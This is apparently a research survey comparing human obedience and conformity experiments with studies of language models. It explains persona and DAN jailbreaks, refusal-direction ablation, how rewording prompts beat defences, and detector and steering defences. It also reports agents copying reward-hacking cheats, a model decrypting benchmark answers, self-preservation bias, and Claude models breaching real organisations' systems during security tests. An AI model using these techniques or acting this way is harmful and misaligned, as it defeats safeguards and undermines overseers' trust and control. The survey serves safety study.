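In *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), researchers gave models different personalities and recorded the shock level at which each withdrew from Milgram's experiment. They discarded runs in which the text strayed from the story. This would presumably have excluded any run in which a model stepped out of the story to refuse to take part, making the remaining runs look more obedient.

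### Obedience or momentum

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models respond to pressure from the authority but also continue the pattern of their own recent actions, regardless of what those actions now mean.

Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the experimenter was present as an authority in every condition and always named the button to press. In Milgram's research, an explicit instruction to raise the voltage mattered more than anything else, and almost nobody chose a high voltage unprompted. A version in which Alice picked the button herself, or in which a timer signaled the next shock, would show whether models also need an order to give high shocks.

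Models were more likely to press again when their comments were deleted, leaving little in the conversation but a list of earlier presses. This supports the momentum explanation, but the comments also contained the models' reasons for hesitating, and losing those could matter just as much. An experimenter could test this by replacing the comments with remarks of the same length about the weather. If obedience stayed low, the reasons weren't what had held the models back.

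MiniMax-M2.5 usually refused at once, but in the plain version, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small got to about the fifth button on average, where Bob first says "Ouch", and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B got to the seventh or eighth, where he says the shocks are very painful. Momentum alone can't explain these later stops, because a pattern should become stronger with every press, so models would be most likely to stop near the beginning. Milgram's participants also tended to stop when the learner began to protest, so protests could be a moderator that people and models share. However, Bob's complaints always came at the same buttons, so the models may have been reacting partly to the numbers.

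Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose hiding the model's earlier presses from it. If momentum is the cause, obedience should fall.

### Guards who follow their descriptions

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had pairs of model agents talk to each other as a prison guard and a prisoner. The prisoner's goal was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five open-weight models but dropped two of the models because they kept making mistakes such as swapping roles.

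The prompt described the guard as abusive or respectful, or gave no description. Compared with no description, calling the guard abusive raised the share of toxic messages in the conversation by 25 percentage points, and calling the guard respectful lowered it by 12. The prisoner's character mattered less. Within a conversation, toxicity usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined, whereas the harassment at Stanford got worse over several days.

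Guards given no description were also sometimes toxic, and Campedelli and colleagues conclude that assigning the role is enough to produce antisocial behaviour. They didn't test an ordinary job for comparison, such as a hotel receptionist refusing a late checkout, so it isn't clear how much of the toxicity came from being a guard. The descriptions clearly had a large effect. This resembles the 1979 mock prisons in which guards became hostile only under authoritarian instructions, but a model may just be following the word "abusive" in its description.

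*Algorithmic Authority* (2026) describes a larger simulation with four newer models and 34,560 episodes, in which guards behaved far more severely than prisoners. It is hard to give these results much weight. The severity scale measures things that guards do, such as giving orders and threatening isolation, so prisoners were bound to score lower. Guards with authoritarian personalities were the harshest, but their prompts had described them as people who believe in firm punishment. The paper also dates its runs with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to September 2025, but neither model came out until that November.

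### Second opinions from a crowd

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many participants went along with the group at least some of the time, although nobody ordered them to and the right answer was easy to see.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, replaced Asch's line-judging task with filling in a missing word, which comes naturally to a language model. They tested six leading models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first completed each of ten sentences 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose from two of the candidate words and two fillers, both alone and after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked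 the less preferred candidate.

The size of the shift depended on which word the group picked. When the group of ten picked a word the model sometimes used on its own, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often on average. The shift was 30 points for a word the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its preferred word, and 24 points for a looser match. When the word gave the sentence a largely different meaning, the group had no effect. Increasing the group from one to five made models conform more, but going from five to ten changed little.

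Asch's participants sometimes gave answers they could see were wrong. The closest equivalent here was a word that the model had never used and that changed the meaning. It moved none of the six models by more than two points. The models behaved more like someone who listens to a second opinion when the choice is close. The test used only ten sentences, and models might be easier to sway on harder questions. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou don't claim that the models felt social pressure.

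### Copying a teammate's cheat

A crowd had much more influence in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), even though the instructions forbade what the crowd had done. The paper's 17 experiments used agents, which are models that can read files, write code and run tests. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The agent could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

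Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid considers whether the "accepted" label served as permission or the teammate's code simply showed the agent a method that worked, and the results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Approval mattered, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 54 of 84 agents still copied the cheat when the record had no labels or mention of acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

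Agents working alone also cheated more often after reading one sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated. Without it, and with no teammates' work to look at, 4 of 68 did. The agents seem to have treated the grading method as a better guide to what was expected of them than the written rule. Robbins suggests in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that Milgram's participants may have interpreted the experimenter's silence about their skipped steps in a similar way.

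When the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents copied it, about as many as without the message. A warning from an honest agent reduced this to 18 of 84. The warning named the faulty test and the rule, so it may have worked more as a reminder than as an example of dissent. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid also presented the same cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied their own. If agents were trying to stay consistent with their past behaviour, as people often do, they should have copied their own attempt more often. Commitment is therefore a less likely reason why giving one answer makes a model more willing to give the next, at least if cheating at code works like answering harmful questions.

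The effect lasted as long as the conversation. Agents went on to a second problem without seeing any teammates' work. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Situational compliance should produce this pattern, since nothing about the model had changed.

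In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and left out the labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so not all language models copy cheating in this way.

### Participants who have read the textbook

Many psychology textbooks describe Milgram's experiment, so a model has almost certainly learned how many people obeyed and that the shocks were fake. A psychologist can turn away volunteers who have heard of the study, but all leading models have been trained on descriptions of it.

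This knowledge could push the results in either direction. A model might obey because most people do in the usual account of the experiment, or because it knows that nobody gets hurt. It might also refuse because textbooks treat obedience in this experiment as a moral failure. Pihlakas and Dagohoy kept the memory test, the shocks and Milgram's final prod, and they don't list recognition among their limitations. Their models differed too much for all of them to have been reproducing Milgram's 65% obedience rate, but those that refused may have recognised the experiment as easily as those that obeyed.

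Campedelli and colleagues told some of their agents that the conversation was part of a study inspired by the Stanford prison experiment. This had only a minor effect on toxicity. Perhaps recognizing the experiment makes little difference, or perhaps the agents had already recognized it from the simulated prison and the roles of guard and prisoner.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) reran Milgram's experiment on a model from the GPT-3 era, before developers trained models to refuse as thoroughly as they do now. The model continued the story at each of the 30 shock levels, and a separate step classified whether its character had given the shock. Obedience declined over the session, and refusals peaked at 300 volts, where the learner stops cooperating. Milgram's participants also began to refuse at 300 volts. The model may have matched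 them because it reacted to the learner or because its training data included Milgram's paper. The researchers therefore also wrote a new scenario about harmful orders that couldn't have been in the training data.

A familiar test can overstate how closely a model's moral judgments match people's. Schröder and colleagues tested four models on moral scenarios from published studies and on reworded versions of them. On the originals, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. On the reworded versions, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

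On a scale from −4 to 4, people changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini changed its ratings by 0.42. Even Centaur, a model trained on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, changed its ratings by only 1.25 points.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists shouldn't replace people with models, and that researchers need to check any apparent match against human answers each time they study something new. This weakness may have shrunk since, because the newer models in the conformity study responded to how close two words were in meaning, which they couldn't have judged from spelling. But the objection doesn't depend only on how capable the models are, because if a model could have learned an experiment's result from its training text, reproducing that result is weak evidence that it behaves like a person.

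Unfamiliar tests avoid some of this difficulty. The word-completion task and the faulty programming tests have no famous result for a model to repeat. In both, answers from other agents or participants clearly changed what models did. However, the programming problems come from a published collection, so a model might recognise them as a test. Neither study includes an authority who keeps insisting, as a disguised version of Milgram's experiment would need to.

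A new experiment also has no human results to compare with. Vaid interprets the spread of cheating as the kind of response to group norms that psychologists have found in people, but no people took part in the experiment. Programmers who saw a colleague's cheat pass the tests might have copied it less often, or needed the "accepted" label more. Researchers would have to give people the same faulty tests and shared record to find out.

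## Measurements inside models during role-play

Comparing answers can't settle whether a model and a person comply for the same reason. Anyone with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes between the prompt and the answer, change some of those numbers, and run the same prompt again. Researchers can't record everything that happens in a person's brain as they decide whether to press a switch.

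### Activations and directions

A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, usually thousands long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. Researchers call these lists activations. Activations change with the prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

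A model's activations at one place in a prompt are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, just as two numbers can mark a point on a map. To find a direction for refusal in that space, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the activations at a fixed place in many prompts that a model should refuse, then subtracts the corresponding average for harmless prompts. The result points from the average harmless prompt to the average prompt that the model should refuse.

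Researchers can then measure how far along the arrow a new prompt lies. They can also compare two arrows by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Such measurements show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to produce the answer. To test whether a direction affects the answer, researchers add it to the activations while the model is running, which they call steering, or remove the part of the activations that lies along it. If this changes the answer much more than the same edit with a random direction does, the direction probably helps to produce the answer.

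In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. In each model, they found one direction in its activations whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made the model refuse harmless ones.

Later work suggests that refusal is usually more complicated than a single direction. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with eight billion or more weights. Even in a model where one direction is enough, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that dozens of components each contribute a little to that direction. "The refusal direction" is therefore a useful simplification.

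### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the refusal direction mostly doesn't represent the model's judgement that a request is harmful. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because formatting marks follow the request.

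When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt seem to reflect whether the model will refuse.

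To check this, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness result is more convincing, because a direction that only made the model unhelpful wouldn't make it say "Certainly". The refusal result is harder to interpret, because a refusal might also begin with "No".

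Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector that reads the harmfulness signal rather than the model's output. On persuasion prompts sent to a Qwen2 model, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter. Persuasion apparently often changes the model's answer without removing the internal signal that the request is harmful.

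Another possible defence, proposed in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is to train models so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusing. The paper found that the signals for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Where the signal weakens under role-play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, applied these methods to role-play. They took harmful requests from two standard test sets and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammar and output format. They placed both versions inside four role-play prompts that cast the model as a professional, such as a threat analyst or military intelligence officer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

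The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and test set, and between 0% and 10.4% with it.

To find out what had changed inside, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones. They did this with and without role-play, and calculated how much of the plain difference survived:

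*score = (role-play difference · plain difference) ÷ (length of plain difference)²*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing is left along that direction.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Averaged over the words of a plain request, the activations are (6, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones, so the plain difference is (4, 3). Inside the role-play, the averages are (7, 4) and (3, 3), a difference of (4, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers in the two differences and adding the products gives 4 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 19. The score is this sum divided by the squared length of the plain difference, 4² + 3² = 25, which gives 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76.

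Suppose that, at the start of the answer, the plain difference is (3, 4) and the role-play difference is (1, 0). The score is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12. The role-play difference is one-fifth as long as the plain difference and points in a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the score is also 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The actual results were similar. On the first test set, for three of the models, requests that the models refused without role-play but answered with it scored 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, the second score was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. Qwen3 never refused under role-play, so this comparison isn't possible for it. The second test set showed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores.

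These models process text from left to right, so text after the request can't change the activations at the request itself. Instructions at the end of the prompt could therefore eliminate refusals without changing the score at the request, which makes the high score there less surprising.

The comparison between answered and refused requests avoids this problem, because the same role-play text surrounded both. The two kinds scored about the same at the request but differed where the answer begins. But activations just before an answer presumably reflect what the model is about to write, so they would differ less between a harmful request and its harmless twin if the model is going to answer both. The low score may therefore partly measure the loss of refusals, and it need not be the cause.

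Chowdhury and colleagues therefore edited the activations where the answer begins. Adding back what role-play had removed restored refusal, for every request in some settings. Removing the harmful-harmless difference from plain requests reduced refusal, and in the most extreme setting the model stopped refusing 96.8% of requests it had previously refused. These results show that the activations can control refusal, but the percentages are probably too high, because they are the best from many settings and were tested on the same requests that the researchers had used to calculate the edits. In Qwen3, adding back what role-play had removed restored refusal almost completely for one role-play prompt and hardly at all for another.

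The edits were also crude. The researchers used a similar method to cancel the scenario's effect and tested it on requests they hadn't used to calculate the edit. Refusals of *harmless* requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An edit that restored the model's ability to act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests shouldn't increase these refusals, and in Gemma the edit seems mostly to have made the model refuse.

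The plain requests also came with a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts didn't, so some of the drop in refusals could come from the missing message. This doesn't apply to Gemma, which had no system message in either case and showed the same internal pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11.

The models were small and open, as is usual in this kind of research. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B with one of the role-play prompts, which raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, a much smaller effect than on most of the small models. When the prompt worked, the internal scores again fell sharply between the request and the start of the answer. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference to its behaviour.

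### Which part of the prompt did the work

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario, and a final part containing the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, this time with the same system message policy throughout. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining replies neither refused nor gave harmful help.

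| Parts around the request | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Output instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and output instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and output instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The persona, the scenario and the output instructions each had little effect alone, but any two together raised harmful help substantially. The persona contributed least. Leaving it out of the full prompt reduced harmful help by about 14 points, while leaving out either of the other parts reduced it by about 29. With Qwen3 included, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful help by 12.4 points. Adding the scenario to the output instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the output instructions to the scenario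 raised it by 53.7.

Adding the persona to the scenario, without the output instructions, still raised harmful help by 31 points. The persona may have some of the same effects as the output instructions, so that it adds less when they are present.

These figures depend on another language model, which labelled whether each reply gave harmful help and marked about one in six as uncertain. In the extreme case where every uncertain label was wrong in the way that most weakens the results, the two large effects would shrink but remain positive, while the persona's effect could disappear or reverse. The persona's effect is therefore the least secure of the three.

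Besides setting the format, the final part tells the model what task to carry out, and in some prompts it sets aside ethical or real-world rules. The result therefore doesn't show that an instruction about format alone would be enough. How much a persona contributes also evidently depends on who it is. These personas were respectable professionals, whereas Qin and colleagues found that a villain persona alone accounted for nearly all of the extra harmful answers in two models.

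One of the study's less prominent results bears on why role-play works. In tests with two of the prompts, the models also received the harmless requests inside the scenario and output instructions. Depending on the model, 32% to 43% of the replies contained harmful assistance that the request hadn't asked for. The researchers found that one of the harmless requests was still harmful, and nobody has independently checked the set, but a few more such mistakes couldn't account for so many replies. A prompt that calls for a report on an attack seems to produce one even when the request inside it is harmless, which looks more like continuing a type of document than giving in to somebody.

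The researchers also looked for the components responsible for the scenario's effect in Llama 3.1 8B, focusing on attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. For each request, they replaced the output of three heads with their output from a run without the scenario, and harmful help fell by 56 points. Replacing the output of random groups of heads had no comparable effect.

These heads influence the answer, but it isn't clear whether they detect make-believe or represent something else. The researchers tested whether they respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of prompt had a large effect, but swapping them between differently worded requests for analysis also changed the rate of harmful answers, by as much as 25 points.

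### A second direction for personas

If role-play worked only by weakening refusal, strengthening refusal should be enough to stop it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested a defence that detects a harmful prompt from the model's activations and then adds the refusal direction throughout the reply. The main model was Falcon-Mamba, which passes information between tokens differently from most language models.

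The defence reduced the success rate of attacks that dictated the opening of the answer from 98.0% to 5.0%, and of attacks that used a fictional setting from 87.0% to 16.5%. Against a persona prompt, it reduced the rate only from 81.5% to 30.0%. With Mistral 7B, a model of the usual design, it didn't help against persona prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan found that countering persona attacks required a second direction as well as the refusal direction, but the resulting fix didn't generalise to other attacks.

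This suggests that a persona prompt changes something besides the tendency to refuse. But the persona tested was DAN, whose prompt includes many instructions about how to reply, so the second direction might reflect those instructions as well as the character. The defence also did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired, so it is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as protection.

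In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default Assistant, which was near one end of the range. Evaluators and consultants were close to it, and bards and ghosts were far away.

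The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's average activations as the Assistant and its average across the roles. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to take on a role completely. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

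Steering the other way, towards the Assistant, made persona jailbreaks less effective. The researchers used prompts from a dataset by Shah, Pour and colleagues. Before steering, these prompts got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. When steering prevented a harmful answer, the model usually redirected the reply to something harmless. One model playing an extremist had recommended sabotage, but after steering it recommended a boycott. So a model can stay in a role, at least loosely, while the Assistant's values shape what it says.

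Distance from the Assistant only moderately predicts harmful answers. The researchers gave a model a role, let it answer an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The correlation between the model's distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default character seems to make harmful behaviour possible, and the new character then largely determines whether it happens. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that a Superman persona made models safer.

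Models also moved away from the Assistant without any jailbreak, especially when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. These models seem to respond mainly to what the user has just written, which isn't much like a person gradually becoming absorbed in a part.

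Some of the Assistant's character comes from human writing. When Lu and colleagues took models that had only been pre-trained and steered them towards the Assistant, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The character may be less distinct in some languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the Assistant direction had an average cosine similarity to the English one of 0.918 in widely used languages, but only 0.713 in languages with little training text. A less distinct default character might be easier to displace, although the similarity figures alone can't show that.

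As a defence, Lu and colleagues kept the activations from falling below the Assistant's typical level on the axis. The best setting they tried cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. About 40% of the harmful answers remained, which suggests that the axis doesn't capture everything a persona prompt does.

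### A persona trained to report on the other

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, gave models a second character whose job was to report honestly on the first. They trained a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the main model answers. Afterwards, a program switches them on, and the "honest persona" reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail. The user and the main model never see the review.

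The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its grading and to deny doing so. When asked to review its own answers, this model never reported exploiting a flaw. With the honest persona switched on, it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama that read the same answers flagged only 46.1%. With the persona on, the trained model therefore seems to have used knowledge that wasn't in the text, such as which flaws it had learned to exploit.

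Dietz and colleagues then tried to jailbreak Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B with the honest persona in place. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the honest persona never approved a harmful answer. When the attacker targeted the honest persona, the persona failed after about four attempts on average, mostly because of role-play involving hypnosis. A short addition to the review instructions protected Qwen's honest persona through 50 further attempts, but similar changes didn't help Gemma's.

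The 30 attempts show that one persona in a model can keep flagging harm when another complies with a harmful request, but they don't show that the model already had a conscience, because the researchers trained the honest persona to find fault. That persona also read the finished answer, so it may have recognised harmful text much as any separate safety filter would. The researchers don't say how many of the 30 attempts got a harmful answer from the main model, and the ones that failed couldn't have tested the honest persona.

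### Why this is not yet a model of Milgram's participants

Recognising that something was wrong wasn't enough to stop some of Milgram's participants, who called the experiment senseless and went on giving shocks. The same seems to be true of a model whose activations still mark a request as harmful while it writes the answer, or whose reasoning trace mentions the risk before it complies.

But a model could represent a request as harmful in itself and still treat the answer as acceptable in a training exercise, so the harm signal at the request doesn't show how the model represents the whole situation. Similarly, the people who threw nitric acid in Orne and Evans's experiment knew that it burns but trusted the researchers to prevent serious harm. Researchers could help to test whether this happens in models by asking Zhao and colleagues' question about harm of the answer as well as the request,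 with the role-play still in place.

The role-play study also gives no evidence of deference, because the models played the colonel rather than taking orders from one. To study deference, researchers would need to keep the request the same, change the rank of the person making it, and look for an internal representation of that rank. If editing that representation changed whether the model refused, its answer would depend on who was asking, somewhat as obedience does in people.

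If anything, the measurements suggest that the models were not under strain. A person who trembles and continues presumably has a strong urge to stop and a stronger urge to go on. In the models, the signal associated with refusal was weak by the time the answer began, so there may have been little left to overcome. The score can't rule out conflict, because it measures only the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and an equal urge to refuse both would cancel out. A model that answered despite a strong refusal signal would be more like the reluctant participant, although the signal still wouldn't show that the model felt distress.

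## Deployed models, and whether they take a situation to be real

The people who made role-play jailbreaks famous typed prompts into ChatGPT and shared the ones that worked, without being able to see the model's activations. Developers have since learned to block many such prompts, but they now also face the problem that a model may doubt its situation is real, which Milgram's critics would recognise.

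### "Do Anything Now"

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. The earliest and most widespread of the large families contained the original "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt and its close variants. Its first prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. These prompts turned ChatGPT into another character and kept repeating that this character didn't have to follow the rules. The most typical one also took points away from the character for refusing. Prompts in a later family were on average more than twice as long, and added claims of special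 access and a demand that the model always answer.

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the jailbreaks on 390 questions about topics that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions. It answered 68.5% with an average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one. The rate without a jailbreak was high because the topics included legal opinions and political campaigning, which models often helped with anyway. On such topics, a jailbreak could even cause a refusal. One character refused to write campaign emails because its prompt had given it a different purpose in life, as we would expect if the model was predicting what that character would do.

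The original family stopped spreading after October 2023. Against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released that November, about 71% of the tested prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The defence seems to have depended on the wording of particular prompts, so rewording them was enough to get past it.

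### How well current models resist

Anthropic now offers its most powerful model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In the first version, introduced in June in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model in under 5% of sessions.

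Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that the model returned with a new classifier, a separate program that screens for misuse. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't cover techniques that nobody has reported yet.

By September, Anthropic had found no "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or for its next model, Opus 5.5. The results for the models' own judgement were more mixed, and newer models were not always harder to persuade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. It also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's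 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent without production safeguards, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested.

Anthropic also found that safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, and it reports the same for Mythos 5.1. But system prompts can also make a model less safe. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than its predecessor but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

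The most credited defences are therefore outside the model. If a manager stands beside the bookshop clerk and ends the call whenever she is about to give away an ending, callers stop getting endings, but the clerk may be as easy to persuade as before. Developers' overall results also combine many kinds of attack, so we can't tell from them how effective a villain persona or a claimed credential still is. The controlled experiments by Qin and colleagues and by Meincke and colleagues are more informative on that point.

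Records of real misuse show that role-play has worked on a deployed model in a serious case, but not how often it works. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The attackers had first tricked Claude with extended role-playing, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because they exclude attackers who went unnoticed and those who gave up after a refusal.

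### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This recognition may appear in the text the model writes or only in its activations. It makes developers' tests harder to interpret, since a model that recognizes a test may not behave as it would with a customer.

Models don't need much special training to tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and compared versions of one, Olmo, from different stages of training. Olmo's awareness of being tested was already present after pre-training, grew during the first stages of post-training and then levelled off. The study also found that what models write about being tested can differ from what they represent internally, so a reasoning trace that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model hasn't detected one.

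Anthropic looks for both kinds. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally represented the situation as a test and that this influenced something it chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, but that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour. It might have made the model more or less careful.

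Recognising that a situation is a test can make a model less honest. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model that was supposed to search the web for hard-to-find facts recognised the benchmark and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports the opposite effect in a newer model, based on a test that peralice calls very tentative. The test used a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when told in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

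This is a large change for one sentence, but the sentence both told the model that it was in a test and hinted that the test was about conduct. A version saying that the benchmark measured speed would help separate these two effects. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good record on tasks built as traps may partly reflect an ability to recognise them.

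Other researchers have changed a model's awareness of being tested directly, by steering its activations. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama. Increasing the awareness lowered the model's self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it left the score nearly unchanged. The paper takes the second result as a sign that models weren't hiding a stronger bias. But only 0.8% of the unsteered model's answers contained words suggesting awareness, so there may have been almost nothing to suppress. Suppression might have a larger effect in a model that often notices tests.

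### Real systems in a supposed simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. It added a fourth in a much longer assessment published in September. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret text by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

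| Model | What it did | What it took the target to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
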